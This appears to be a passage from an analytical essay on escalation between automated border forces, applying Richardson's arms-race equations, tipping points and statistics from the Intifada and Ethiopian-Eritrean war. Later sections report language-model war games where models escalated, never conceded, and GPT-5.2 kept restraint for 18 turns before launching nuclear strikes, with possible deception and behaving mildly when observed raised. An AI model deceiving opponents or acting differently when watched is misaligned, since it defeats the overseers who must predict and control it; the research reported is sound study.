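Game theorists have studied a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the 1970s. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that tit-for-tat is vulnerable because players can misinterpret a move.

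Suppose two players, A and B, both use tit-for-tat and have been cooperating when A mistakes one of B's cooperative moves for a defection. A defects in the next round, B copies that in the round after, and the two take turns retaliating until another error interrupts them. In terms of the border loop, tit-for-tat has a response ratio of exactly 1, so a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, and errors accumulate. If the players are as likely to mistake cooperation for defection as the reverse, they end up cooperating only half the time, however rare the mistakes are. If they can only mistake cooperation for defection, both eventually defect in every round.

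Generosity brings the ratio below 1. If each player ignores an apparent defection one time in five, each retaliation has only an 80% chance of provoking the next. A single misread move then leads to an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 retaliations, instead of an endless series.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity with two other remedies for noise. A generous version of tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. A contrite version, which does not answer retaliation for its own mistaken defections, restored cooperation faster against players that had adapted, and without the risk of exploitation. The third strategy, Pavlov, which switches its move whenever its last payoff was low, proved unreliable.

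Their noise consisted of errors in carrying out a move, and the choice of remedy depends on the type of error. When a gust pushes one of A's drones towards the border, A's software can identify the move as its own side's error and not retaliate when B reacts. When A's radar shows an approach that never happened, the software does not register a mistake, so contrition is not triggered. Generosity covers both cases, but an opponent can exploit it. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, likewise finds that the most forgiving strategies generally perform best under noise but are also easier to exploit.

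### Missed attacks and false retaliation

How much to forgive depends on how harmful it is to ignore a real attack compared with answering a false one. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) gives a way to compare the two by modelling a coalition of four states that votes on whether to retaliate after an incident. In one example, each state has an 85% chance of voting to retaliate if the attack is real and a 5% chance if it is not. The same calculation applies to four sensors on a drone. The table gives the results for four independent votes.

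| Votes required | Retaliates against a real attack | Retaliates when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Aambø chooses between such rules with Youden's J, which subtracts the false positive rate from the true positive rate. The best rule here requires two votes and has a J of 0.974. Across 13 sets of probabilities, most of them less favourable than this one, the two-vote rule led to retaliation against 92% of real attacks and 12% of false ones on average.

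Youden's J gives the two rates equal weight, which would suit a patrol only if attacks were about as common as harmless incidents and the two kinds of mistake were equally harmful. Requiring three votes instead of two misses an extra 9.8% of real attacks and avoids false retaliation in 1.35% of harmless incidents. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, three votes are better than two when harmless incidents outnumber attacks by more than about seven to one. Above about 780 to one, a unanimous vote is better still. On a quiet border, where there may be thousands of gusts and stray birds for every attack, the best rule is much stricter than the one that maximises J.

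A single vote also leaves out the possibility of waiting. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who can raise the alarm at once or wait for more signals, and who must consider how long a response would take. The choice also depends on whether the signals are independent or correlated. Aambø assumes that votes are independent, but calls this highly unlikely for real allies, who share intelligence and influence one another. Sensors can share errors too. If all four are cameras facing the same glint, they will vote the same way, and the false alarm rate will be 5% whether the rule requires one vote or four.

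## Thresholds and ceilings on the response

Unlike the forces in Richardson's equations, few real forces respond in strict proportion to a provocation. Designers often give software a *dead band*, a range of small signals that it ignores, so that noise doesn't trigger a response. Forces also jump between alert levels, and a swarm that has armed its last drone cannot respond any further.

Even an ideal strategy can take this form. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) describes a model of a missile war in which each side can fire at any rate from zero to a fixed maximum. The best strategy is to fire at the maximum rate and then stop, with no rates in between.

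A dead band makes a pair of swarms look more stable than it is. Suppose each swarm ignores the first 10 percentage points of the other's posture and aims for 1.5 times the excess. If both are at 20%, each aims for 15%, and both fall back to zero. If both are at 40%, each aims for 45%, and they climb until every drone is armed. The boundary is at 30%, where each swarm's target equals its current level.

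Alert levels can hold two opposing swarms at partial readiness. Suppose each swarm arms 30% of its drones when it detects more than 10% armed on the other side, and all of them when it detects more than 50%. If one swarm falsely detects 12%, both end up with 30% armed. Neither then stands down, because each still detects 30% on the other side. If the second threshold were 25% instead of 50%, the same false alarm would lead both to arm all their drones.

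### Two calm swarms with a tipping point

A smooth curve can combine a weak response to small signals with a ceiling. Suppose the two identical swarms follow these equations, with posture in tens of percentage points, so that 10 means every drone:

x' = −ax + 10y²/(16 + y²)

y' = −ay + 10x²/(16 + x²)

The standing-down rate, a, is initially 1 per second. The table gives the level at which one swarm settles if the other holds a steady posture.

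| Steady posture of the other side | Level the swarm settles at | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.86 |

Two swarms at the same level stay there only if that level provokes an equal response. Setting x = y and x' = 0 gives x(16 + x²) = 10x², so either x = 0 or x² − 10x + 16 = 0, which has the solutions 2 and 8. The pair therefore has three resting states: calm at 0, a tipping point at 2 (20%) and engagement at 8 (80%).

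The linear test from Richardson's equations uses the slope of the response at the resting level. At a resting level of zero, the slope is zero, so the loop gain is zero and small disturbances die away as fast as if each swarm had no opponent. This is the best possible result on the test, yet if something pushes both sides to 21%, they climb to 80%.

The test gives the right result close to each resting state. At 20% the slope is 1.6 and the loop gain is 2.56, so the pair moves up or down away from that level. At 80% the slope is 0.4 and the loop gain is 0.16, so engagement is stable too. "Stable" means only that the pair returns after a small enough push, and the slope does not show how small the push must be.

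The size of the push needed to tip the pair also depends on whether it reaches one side or both. If a gust raises only A's posture and B starts at zero, A has to reach about 38% before the pair tips, compared with 20% when both rise together. Disturbances that affect both sides, such as a storm or a jamming signal, are therefore more dangerous to this pair than a fault on one side.

Noise can also eventually push the pair past the tipping point, which a stable linear pair does not have. Suppose rapid gusts hit both patrols alike and would typically make an unprovoked swarm's posture vary by 2 percentage points. The pair would then tip after about six weeks on average, or about half an hour if the typical variation were 3 points.

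### Why the pair does not come back

A temporary provocation can leave both swarms engaged after it ends. Suppose an outside disturbance raises both postures by 10 percentage points per second, on top of the swarms' responses to each other. If it lasts two seconds, both postures reach about 13% and then return to zero. If it lasts three seconds, both reach about 22% and continue rising to 80% after the disturbance stops.

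This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. A steady outside push of 4.2 percentage points per second on both sides is enough to tip a calm pair into engagement, and the pair stays engaged at 80% after the push is removed. To bring the pair back down by the same means, both governments would have to recall drones at a steady 11 percentage points per second, on top of the normal standing-down. A diplomatic settlement that only removed the original cause would leave the pair engaged.

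Raising the standing-down rate, a, far enough removes the engaged state. The two upper resting states are the solutions of ax² − 10x + 16a = 0, which exist only if 100 is at least 64a², which means a is at most 1.25. At 1.25 the tipping point and the engaged state meet at 40%, and above 1.25 both disappear.

The largest ratio in the table is also 1.25, so a swarm's reaction is never more than 1.25 times the posture it sees. The more heavily armed swarm sees a posture no higher than its own, so if a exceeds 1.25, it stands down faster than it reacts and its level falls. The higher of the two levels therefore keeps falling until both swarms are calm. If only A changes its software and B keeps a rate of 1, A needs a rate above about 1.54.

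A rate just above the limit works slowly. At 1.26 per second, a pair that starts at 80% takes 37 seconds to fall to 10%. It spends most of that time near 40%, where reaction and standing-down almost cancel. At 1.5 per second, the same fall takes about five seconds.

The limit of 1.25 assumes no standing hostility. If a is 1.3 and each side adds 3 percentage points per second regardless of the other, a tipping point returns at 30% and an engaged state at 47%. To rule out a second stable state at any level of standing hostility, a must exceed the steepest slope of the response, which is about 1.62 and occurs at a posture of 23%. An analyst who knows that the swarms rest at zero can use the ratio, but otherwise the slope is safer.

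### Soft and hard loss of stability

The shape of the response also determines what happens when a delay in standing down becomes too long. In the linear equations, the swings then grow forever. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* adds curvature to the response and derives an equation for the size of the swings, r, when the delay is close to the threshold:

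r' = K₁μr + K₂r³

Here μ is the delay minus the threshold, so it is negative when the delay is below the threshold. K₁ is always positive, so the resting level becomes unstable when μ becomes positive. The sign of K₂ depends on how the response bends.

If K₂ is negative, the cubic term limits the swings, and they level off at a size proportional to the square root of μ. Faria and Martynyuk call this lasting cycle around the old resting level a "soft" crisis. When the delay is only slightly over the threshold, the swings are small, which gives operators some warning.

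If K₂ is positive, the cubic term adds to the growth, and nothing in the equation stops the swings from growing. Faria and Martynyuk call this a "hard" crisis and compare it to a powder keg. Even before the delay reaches the threshold, when μ is negative, only small swings die away, and those larger than √(K₁|μ|/K₂) grow. This critical size is another tipping point, and it falls to zero as the delay approaches the threshold.

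Swings neither grow nor shrink when (a + k) times the delay is about 1.57, so the identical swarms with a = 1 and k = 0.8 have a delay threshold of 0.87 seconds. If the delay is 1 second and the swarms react less strongly to large swings, the swings grow only until the effective reaction rate has fallen to about 0.57. If the delay is 0.8 seconds, the pair is stable by the linear test, but if the swarms react more strongly to large swings, a disturbance that raises the effective rate above about 0.96 will grow.

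Faria and Martynyuk express the difference in terms of propaganda. They expect stable cycles if people tire of hatred as arsenals become huge, and an explosion if more missiles bring ever more hatred. Their formula for K₂ supports this when the hatred responds to the opponent's arms, but the sign reverses when it responds to a country's own arms. A standing-down rate that increases at high levels also pushes the system towards a hard loss of stability, because a strong correction based on old information overshoots further. An emergency recall for large build-ups could therefore make matters worse unless it used current information.

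The result describes only small swings close to the threshold, so it cannot show that a hard loss of stability ends in "catastrophic collision". The swings might instead reach a ceiling and continue there. The formula also assumes that the response has no quadratic terms, meaning that it bends symmetrically above and below the resting level. The curve in the previous example fails this condition at 80%, where it flattens above and steepens below. The method still works for such responses, but the quadratic terms can change the answer.

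### Intriligator and Brito's regions

Thresholds also matter on the slower time scale of arsenals, where the question is whether a government would choose to attack. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, argue that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race to war. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, explain the diagram behind this argument. The diagram plots one state's missiles against the other's, and straight lines divide it into regions.

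Each line depends on how many missiles would survive a first strike. State A attacks if its strike would leave B with too few missiles to inflict unacceptable casualties in return. B deters A if enough of its missiles would survive to do so. The *cone of mutual deterrence* is the area where each state deters the other. The *region of initiation* is near the origin, where arsenals are small. In its centre, both states have a reason to strike first, and each knows that the other does.

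A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose each missile in a first strike destroys half an enemy missile on average. A state attacks if fewer than 50 enemy missiles would survive, and is deterred if at least 100 would. With equal arsenals, both states would attack if they had fewer than 100 missiles each, and both are deterred if they have at least 200. Disarming from 300 missiles each to 80 would therefore take them from mutual deterrence into the region where each wants to strike first. (At zero missiles there is nothing to strike with, so complete disarmament is a separate case.)

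The number of enemy missiles that each missile can destroy matters as much as the size of the arsenals. If better accuracy raises this number from 0.5 to 0.8, two states with 200 missiles each would have only 40 left after an attack, which gives them a reason to attack, while two states with 1,000 each would still have 200 left. In this sense, Intriligator and Brito consider the Soviet-American build-up of the 1960s and 1970s insurance against better weapons. If each missile can destroy one or more others, the cone disappears at any arsenal size, because the two sides cannot both have a surplus over each other. This might be the case for reusable armed drones, which can each shoot down several opponents.

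Mayer (1986) objected in *Arms Races and War Initiation* that the regions depend on questionable assumptions about when states attack and how a nuclear war would go. Most of the alternatives Mayer tried suggest that arms races are unlikely to bring a stable peace, and that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would not make war more likely. At least one has no region of mutual deterrence. Intriligator and Brito (1986) replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* that a theoretical model's results depend entirely on its assumptions. That is true, but it also weakens any argument from the diagram for keeping large arsenals.

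The model is also limited for the border patrols because it describes a deliberate choice. Zagare and Kilgour point out that it assumes each state wants to attack and is held back only by the losses it would suffer. Writers in this tradition themselves regard accidental war as the main danger once both states are deterred. Two swarms with a tipping point could escalate after a gust of wind, however well their governments deter each other.

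### The claims of chaos

In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers reported that arms-race models can behave *chaotically*. A chaotic system follows fixed rules without randomness, but tiny differences in its starting point grow so fast that nobody can predict it far ahead. The physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed in *Nature* in 1984 that this loss of predictability might correspond to the outbreak of war. He again used chaos to model crisis instability in *Chaos As A Tool for Exploring Questions of International Security* (1994).

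The standard example is a rule for a quantity y between 0 and 1, which moves in steps such as years:

next y = 4βy(1 − y)

In *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, Faber and Koppelaar (1995) list the model's four kinds of behaviour. Up to β = 0.75, y settles at one value. Between 0.75 and 0.862 it alternates between two values, and from there to 0.892 its cycles get longer as β rises. Above 0.892 it can be chaotic. At β = 1, starting values of 0.400 and 0.401 lead to 0.92 and 0.47 after nine steps.

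The chaos depends on two features of the rule. First, the response rises and then falls, so the next value of y is highest when y is 0.5 and much lower when y is 0.9. A response that only rises and levels off, like that of the two swarms, can't produce chaos in this way. Second, y jumps all the way to its new value at each step. If it moved only a tenth of the way each time, it would settle at 0.75 even with β = 1. Software that updates many times a second while posture changes over about a second resembles the gradual version. A swarm would come closer to the chaotic version if it retreated from a much stronger opponent and adjusted in large, infrequent jumps.

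Later models also produced chaos only under certain conditions. Hill (1992) found it only in the last and most complex of three models. *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997) reported it in a model with discrete steps and unequal, curved responses, as long as neither nation had an absolute advantage in both its armaments and its ability to pay for them. In 1998 Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono added deterrence and the effect of large differences in armaments to Richardson's equations. According to Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998), they found that slow responses to a crisis made the outcome more chaotic.

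The evidence that real arms races are chaotic is very weak. Faber and Koppelaar examined Saperstein's test, which used the military spending of five European powers in the mid-1930s. Saperstein estimated the parameters of each equation from only two observations. Of the 12 equations, 10 fell in the stable range, one in the range of alternating values and one, for the Soviet response to Germany, in the chaotic range. Saperstein also didn't check whether chaotic races led to war more often than stable ones. The claims about chaos are a reason to check whether an automated force's response falls at high provocation, but not to expect chaos.

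### How a missed tipping point shows

A pair with a tipping point typically passes every small test but fails to return to its resting level after one large disturbance, even when the cause has gone. If the loop gain were above 1 at the resting level, small disturbances would grow too. Past the tipping point, the two sides can stay engaged without a second provocation or a software fault, though investigators may look for one.

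The table shows what testers would see if they pushed both of the swarms with a = 1 to the same level and then left them alone.

| Both sides pushed to | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | Below 1% after 1.9 seconds |
| 10% | Below 1% after 3.2 seconds |
| 15% | Below 1% after 4.6 seconds |
| 19% | Below 1% after 7.4 seconds |
| 21% | Above 70% after 8.3 seconds |
| 30% | Above 70% after 4.5 seconds |

A team that stopped testing at 15% would have three successful tests. The recovery times still give a warning, because they increase more than the larger pushes alone would explain. A swarm without an opponent would fall from 19% to 1% in 2.9 seconds, less than half the time the pair takes. Observers could also misjudge a push just above the tipping point. Three seconds after a push to 21%, both sides are at only about 26%, and the movement looks more like a slow recovery than the start of an escalation.

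Neither side can test the two real forces against each other, but each can measure its own response curve. Engineers hold a simulated opponent at a series of levels from zero to 100% and record the level at which their own swarm settles. They then use an assumed curve for the other side to find its response to each result. If that response is higher than the opponent's starting level at any point, the pair will escalate from there.

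## Estimating the parameters from records, tests and war games

The calculations so far took the rates, delays and errors as given. A government can measure its own side's values but has to infer the opponent's from observation, and it needs both to calculate the loop gain precisely.

### Testing one's own system

A single test against a simulated opponent can supply A's delay, response ratio and rates. Suppose engineers keep the opponent at zero, then raise it abruptly to 10% and leave it there. A's posture doesn't move for 0.4 seconds, reaches 5.1% at 1.4 seconds and settles at 8%.

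The delay is the initial pause of 0.4 seconds. The response ratio is the settled level, 8%, divided by the signal, which gives 0.8. In Richardson's equations, a side covers 63% of the distance to its new level in 1/a seconds, where a is the standing-down rate. Here the side reached 5.1%, which is 63% of 8%, one second after the pause, so a is 1 per second. The reaction rate, k, is a times the response ratio, or 0.8 per second.

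When the engineers return the simulated opponent to zero, A's posture should fall along the same curve as it rose, after the same pause. If it falls more slowly, a single standing-down rate does not describe the software. If it overshoots in either direction, A is probably using an old report of its own posture.

The result also depends on where the test signal enters the system. Engineers can feed simulated readings straight into the software and repeat the test thousands of times, but this bypasses the sensors, which may overestimate what they detect. Flying real target drones past the sensors includes those errors in the test, but each run costs much more. Comparing a few flights with many simulated runs shows how much the sensors contribute to the result.

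Even a good measurement may not settle whether a pair is stable. Suppose A's ratio varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 25 runs give an average of 0.8. The standard error is 0.1/√25 = 0.02, so the true average probably lies between 0.76 and 0.84. If B's ratio is 1.2, the loop gain is probably between 0.91 and 1.01, a range that includes the stability threshold of 1.

To measure ordinary noise, engineers keep the simulated opponent steady and record how much A's posture varies. Rare errors take much longer to rule out. If a system runs for 300 hours without a false trigger, the true rate could still be one per 100 hours, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of running that long without one. Ruling out a rate above one a year with the same confidence takes three years without a false trigger, or a month with 36 systems whose errors are independent.

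### Observing the opponent

A's engineers cannot run these tests on B's software. They can record B's behaviour on the border, but there each side is reacting to the other. If both patrols rest with 10% of their drones armed, for example, B may have a response ratio of 0.8 and keep 2% armed regardless of what A does, or it may ignore A and keep 10% armed. Records of the two patrols at rest would be the same in both cases.

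Random disturbances produce more varied records, but these can mislead. Let r be A's response ratio and s be B's. Suppose that winds shift the two postures by random amounts, u and v, which change every hour, and that an observer records both postures once they have settled:

x = ry + u

y = sx + v

If the observer plots A's posture against B's and fits a line, its slope is not r but:

(rσv² + sσu²)/(σv² + s²σu²)

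Here σu² and σv² are the variances of the disturbances on A's side and B's side. The table gives the slope when B's ratio is 0.8.

| A's true response ratio | Slope if disturbances are equally large on both sides | Slope if they are ten times as large on B's side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

In the first row, A does not react to B, yet its apparent response in the middle column is about half of what B does. The two postures are related only because B reacts to A. More data of the same kind would not help, because the records yield only three numbers (the variance of each posture and the covariance between them) and there are four unknowns (the two ratios and the variances of the two disturbances).

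The last column is nearly correct because almost all the disturbances start on B's side, so A's movements are mostly reactions. A single disturbance can be enough to estimate A's ratio if the observer knows where it started. If both ratios are 0.8 and a fault pushes B up by 1 point, B ends up 2.8 points higher and A 2.2 points higher. Dividing A's rise by B's gives A's ratio, 0.8, whereas dividing it by the original 1-point push would give 2.2, which includes the feedback.

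To estimate B's ratio, A therefore needs disturbances that start on its own side and reach B only through A's posture. A military exercise that A scheduled months earlier would qualify, since it is not a response to anything B has just done. But B may react less to a known exercise than to a real approach, and an unannounced exercise could provoke the escalation A wants to avoid. A storm over the whole border does not qualify, because it moves both patrols directly.

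Precise timing can also help. If B needs a second to react and A records both postures ten times a second, B's movement during any tenth of a second cannot be a response to A's movement in the same tenth. The analyst can then estimate how B's movement depends on both sides' postures a second earlier. This works if the random disturbances don't persist and no common cause reaches the two sides at different times.

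When the records are too coarse for that, statisticians can compare periods with disturbances of different sizes. Two periods give six numbers for six unknowns if the response ratios stay the same and the disturbances on the two sides are unrelated. *Primed for death* uses this kind of method to separate the same-day effects that killings of police officers and killings by police officers have on each other.

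### Arms spending and the Ethiopian-Eritrean war

Most attempts to estimate Richardson's equations have used military budgets, and the evidence for stable equations is limited. Smith explains that researchers have to choose a measure, such as the logarithm of spending or its share of national income, as well as an exchange rate, a number of time lags and a period. If a test fails, the equations or one of these choices may be wrong. Even a good fit may mean little, because a researcher can keep changing the choices until the result confirms what they already believed.

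Smith adds that last year's arms usually predict this year's very well. Prediction would be even easier for drones recorded ten times a second, because a swarm's posture hardly changes between readings. A model without any reaction to the opponent could then predict almost every reading correctly, so a close fit is not evidence that the two sides are reacting to each other.

Event records, which list what each side did to the other day by day, come closer to the border loop. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues used them to study the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from May 1998 to May 2000, and about three years before and after it. They took events from GDELT, a database of news reports. A standard scale gives each action a score between −10 and 10 for its effect on relations. The researchers treated each side's total score for a day as its escalation,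 and the running sum of those totals as its level of hostility.

They then tested for *Granger causality*, which means that past values of one series improve the forecast of another. Before, during and after the war, each side's daily actions and accumulated hostility helped to predict the other side's actions. But a side's own accumulated hostility did not help to predict its own next actions. Under Richardson's equations it should, because the term −ax makes a side stand down faster the higher its own level is.

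The data support a reaction to the other side but not the standing-down term. This is a serious failure for estimating the loop gain, because the response ratio, k/a, requires a standing-down rate. The measure may be part of the problem, since news reports probably cover an attack more reliably than a gradual return to barracks. Beckmann and colleagues consider this kind of explanation but think it more likely that the model does not fit.

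They also found that fighting came in three large peaks, which matched major campaigns, and that the rainy season held up motorised troops. Richardson's smooth curves cannot represent either effect. This criticism applies to a shooting war, and Beckmann and colleagues say that it need not affect the original use of the equations for arms races.

Their paper also reports simulations of an extended model rather than of this war. The model had three parties and random settings, and a party could also calm another down. Most trials failed to settle, and in an example run of 100, 13 did. That share depends on the range of the random settings, and weaker reactions would have produced more stable trials, so it is little help in judging whether two particular forces would settle.

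### Retaliation in the Second Intifada

The most useful estimates for this purpose come from the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. In *The Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman related each day's deaths on each side to deaths on both sides over the previous two weeks. Their data ran until January 2005, by which time more than 3,300 Palestinians and 1,000 Israelis had died. They found that Israel reacted to Palestinian violence but found no evidence that Palestinians reacted to Israeli violence, so if they were right, there was no feedback loop.

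Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher argued in 2010 that both sides in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict retaliated. Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, explain that the 2010 study got a different result from earlier work by counting rockets fired from Gaza as well as Israeli deaths. A rocket that kills nobody may still be retaliation, so counting only deaths can miss a response. The 2010 study also used a time span of four or five days for deaths and 22 days for rockets.

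Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, objected to the statistics. One concern was that the pattern of violence may have changed during the period, in which case a single set of estimates would not describe all of it. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011), in *Reply to Golan et al*, answered that a standard test had found no such problem and that they had allowed for differences between years. Another concern was that the usual tests assume that errors follow a bell curve. Asali and colleagues agree that the errors are far from a bell curve, because no Israelis died on 81% of the days and no Palestinians on 39%.

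Asali and colleagues kept Jaeger and Paserman's count of deaths and still found retaliation on both sides. They calculated a "kill-ratio", in effect a response ratio, which is the number of people one side eventually kills for each of its own dead, assuming that the other side does not retaliate. They estimated that 1.276 Palestinians were killed for each Israeli death and 0.086 Israelis for each Palestinian death. The published version, *The cycle of violence in the Second Intifada* (2017), gives nearly the same figures.

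Multiplying the two ratios gives a loop gain of about 0.11, so each full round of retaliation was about a ninth as large as the last. By this measure, the violence was mutual but far from runaway. Retaliation for retaliation would have raised the death toll from a steady series of new attacks by only about 12%. Asali and colleagues point out that Palestinian groups faced tight limits on movement and that Israeli forces stopped many attacks, so the low Palestinian ratio does not reflect restraint. It measures only the attacks that got through, and it could have risen quickly if those groups had acquired better weapons.

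The evidence for a Palestinian response is fairly good, but two of the arguments for it are weak. Asali and colleagues dropped the time lags that seemed to have little effect and then found a significant response in the rest, but choosing lags this way makes significance more likely. They also suggest that Jaeger and Paserman missed the response because the standard test was inaccurate, but in their own simulations the test produces too many false positives, which cannot explain a failure to find a response. The better evidence is the Palestinian kill-ratio of 0.094 in Jaeger and Paserman's original model, which was already significant.

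Asali and colleagues go too far in calling the relationship "genuinely causal". They argue that the errors in their model are unrelated from one day to the next, so nothing they left out of the model could have produced the result. But if a political event led to an Israeli operation on the same day and a Palestinian attack the next day, the attack would look like retaliation without leaving a pattern in the errors.

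The estimates also vary with the period. When Asali and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2007, the Israeli ratio fell from 1.23 to 0.98 and the Palestinian ratio from 0.094 to 0.053, which more than halves the loop gain. *Violence and cooperation in geopolitical conflicts* (2024), by the same researchers, uses daily incidents instead of deaths and also finds cycles of cooperation.

Records like these can also show how long a response takes. According to *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians*, attacks on civilians by the Islamic State group peaked two days after governments' verbal attacks on it and continued for another two weeks. Daily data cannot show delays much shorter than a day, so records for drones would need to be about a million times finer.

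### Opponents who choose

A basic objection to all these estimates is that opponents do not follow a rule. A government considers what it wants and what the other side will do next, and it may respond differently to the same move at different times. Its "response ratio" is then only an average of past decisions and may not apply to the next one.

Records of past crises offer considerable support for this objection. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) analysed records of actions and statements in 475 international crises. They trained a model to predict, from what had happened so far, how much longer a crisis would last. The results supported neither the theory that threats provoke a spiral of retaliation nor the theory that they deter one. Crises tended to last longer after troops were mobilised, while battles and retreats tended to come shortly before the end.

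Douglass and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Their measure also treats a move as escalatory if it prolongs the crisis, so a decisive battle can count as de-escalation. They used sentences in a written account as their unit of time, which rules out any estimate of a reaction rate. Still, if governments followed a simple rule of action and reaction, a clearer pattern would probably have emerged from so many crises.

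A good fit to the records would not show that an opponent reacts automatically. Smith notes that the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the best strategies in a nuclear war. An opponent who calculates every move could therefore leave the same records as one who reacts automatically, but respond differently once the situation changes.

With pre-programmed systems, people make the strategic choice before the encounter, when they write the software. An analyst can therefore use Richardson's equations for the encounter and treat the choice of software as a separate, slower contest between governments. An estimate of B's response ratio is valid only until B updates its software or switches it to another mode. A may not notice either change until B's drones behave differently.

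The reply is weaker if the software learns during the encounter, because records from the first minute may not describe its behaviour in the tenth. It fails more completely if the software plans ahead, because B's response then depends on its prediction of A's actions as well as on A's posture. Suppose both sides have a response ratio of 0.8 and A cuts its own to 0.4. If B's rule is fixed, the loop gain falls from 0.64 to 0.32. But a planner that detects A's restraint might treat it as an opportunity and raise B's ratio to 2.6, bringing the loop gain to 1.04.

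Something similar happened in the nuclear crises that Payne simulated with language models. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Payne concludes that its opponents escalated because they did not expect an aggressive response.

An opponent can also deceive the observer. B could respond mildly whenever it knows that A is recording, or use decoys to make A record approaches that never took place. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn it chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, which a random accident in the simulation then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini, its opponent, had used GPT-5.2's record to predict a conventional attack. Payne leaves open whether the earlier restraint was meant to deceive, but the prediction failed either way.

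More data from the calm period would only have made an analyst more confident in the wrong ratio. An opponent that may plan or deceive may be capable of more than its past behaviour shows.

### War games with people

War games let researchers study situations that have never happened. The American research organisation RAND described one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could set how much those systems did without approval. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

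The players also changed the autonomy settings during the conflict, partly to signal resolve and commitment. In the border loop, this would mean changing the response ratio or the delay in the middle of an encounter, which an analyst who treats the settings as fixed would miss. RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A system with that weakness would respond to the other side's build-up but not to its attempts to stand down.

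The game does not provide numbers for the equations, because it was a single exploratory exercise and because the organisers' assumptions largely determine how the machines behave in any war game. If the organisers assume that an autonomous system fires within a second, the game can show how the players respond, but not whether a real system would do so. War games are better for finding variables that the analyst has left out, such as the signalling value of the autonomy setting, than for measuring those already in the model.

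### Language models as players

Researchers can run games between language models far more often than games between people. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

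Developers have replaced those models several times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The design also has the same problem as observations on the border, because all eight nations reacted to one another at once. Most of the models escalated even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The nations' reactions could have amplified small moves, or each nation could have been going to arm anyway, which in Richardson's terms is standing hostility. Rivera and colleagues' escalation score, calculated from the severity of each nation's actions, does not separate these explanations.

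Each game in Payne's 2026 tournament had only two players, who moved at the same time. Players took 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those that involved actual nuclear use or more serious steps. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

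These percentages measure how often a model de-escalated. They are not response ratios, because a model that answers with a slightly stronger threat and one that answers with an all-out attack both count as not de-escalating. The tournament also included only one game between two copies of each model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for all 40 turns, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 finished in seven, but another run might have gone differently.

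The simulation did, however, contain the kind of outside disturbance needed to estimate a ratio. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, an accident had a 5, 10 or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw only the resulting action and did not know it was an accident. An analyst could compare the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move after the same choice without one. If accidents made actions 150 points more severe on Payne's scale, and the opponents' next moves were 90 points more severe as a result, the immediate response would be 0.6 of the provocation.

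The comparison would have to account for accidents being more likely when the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be high. At those probabilities, 268 actions would also include only about 13 to 40 accidents, which is enough to estimate a rough average but not a reliable ratio for each model.

Payne also cites an earlier tournament, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A ratio is easier to measure in that game, because the analyst can count how often a model answers a defection with a defection. In the tournament, Google's Gemini retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even in hostile environments, which badly hurt their results.

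The most direct method would be to run a language model against a scripted opponent, raise the opponent's level by a known amount at a chosen turn, and record how the model responds over the following turns. Researchers could repeat this hundreds of times at different levels, with and without a deadline, and with different wordings of the same situation. The wording matters because, in a 2024 comparison cited by Payne, language models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. A ratio measured this way would describe only that model under those instructions, not a human government or the next version of the model.

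## Checking the approach against automated markets

In financial markets, automated systems with opposing interests have reacted to each other at machine speed for years and left detailed records. The two booksellers' programs on Amazon were a small case with simple rules. The "flash crash" of American share prices on 6 May 2010 is a harder test of whether loop gain can explain a real runaway, because it involved thousands of participants and economists still disagree about it.

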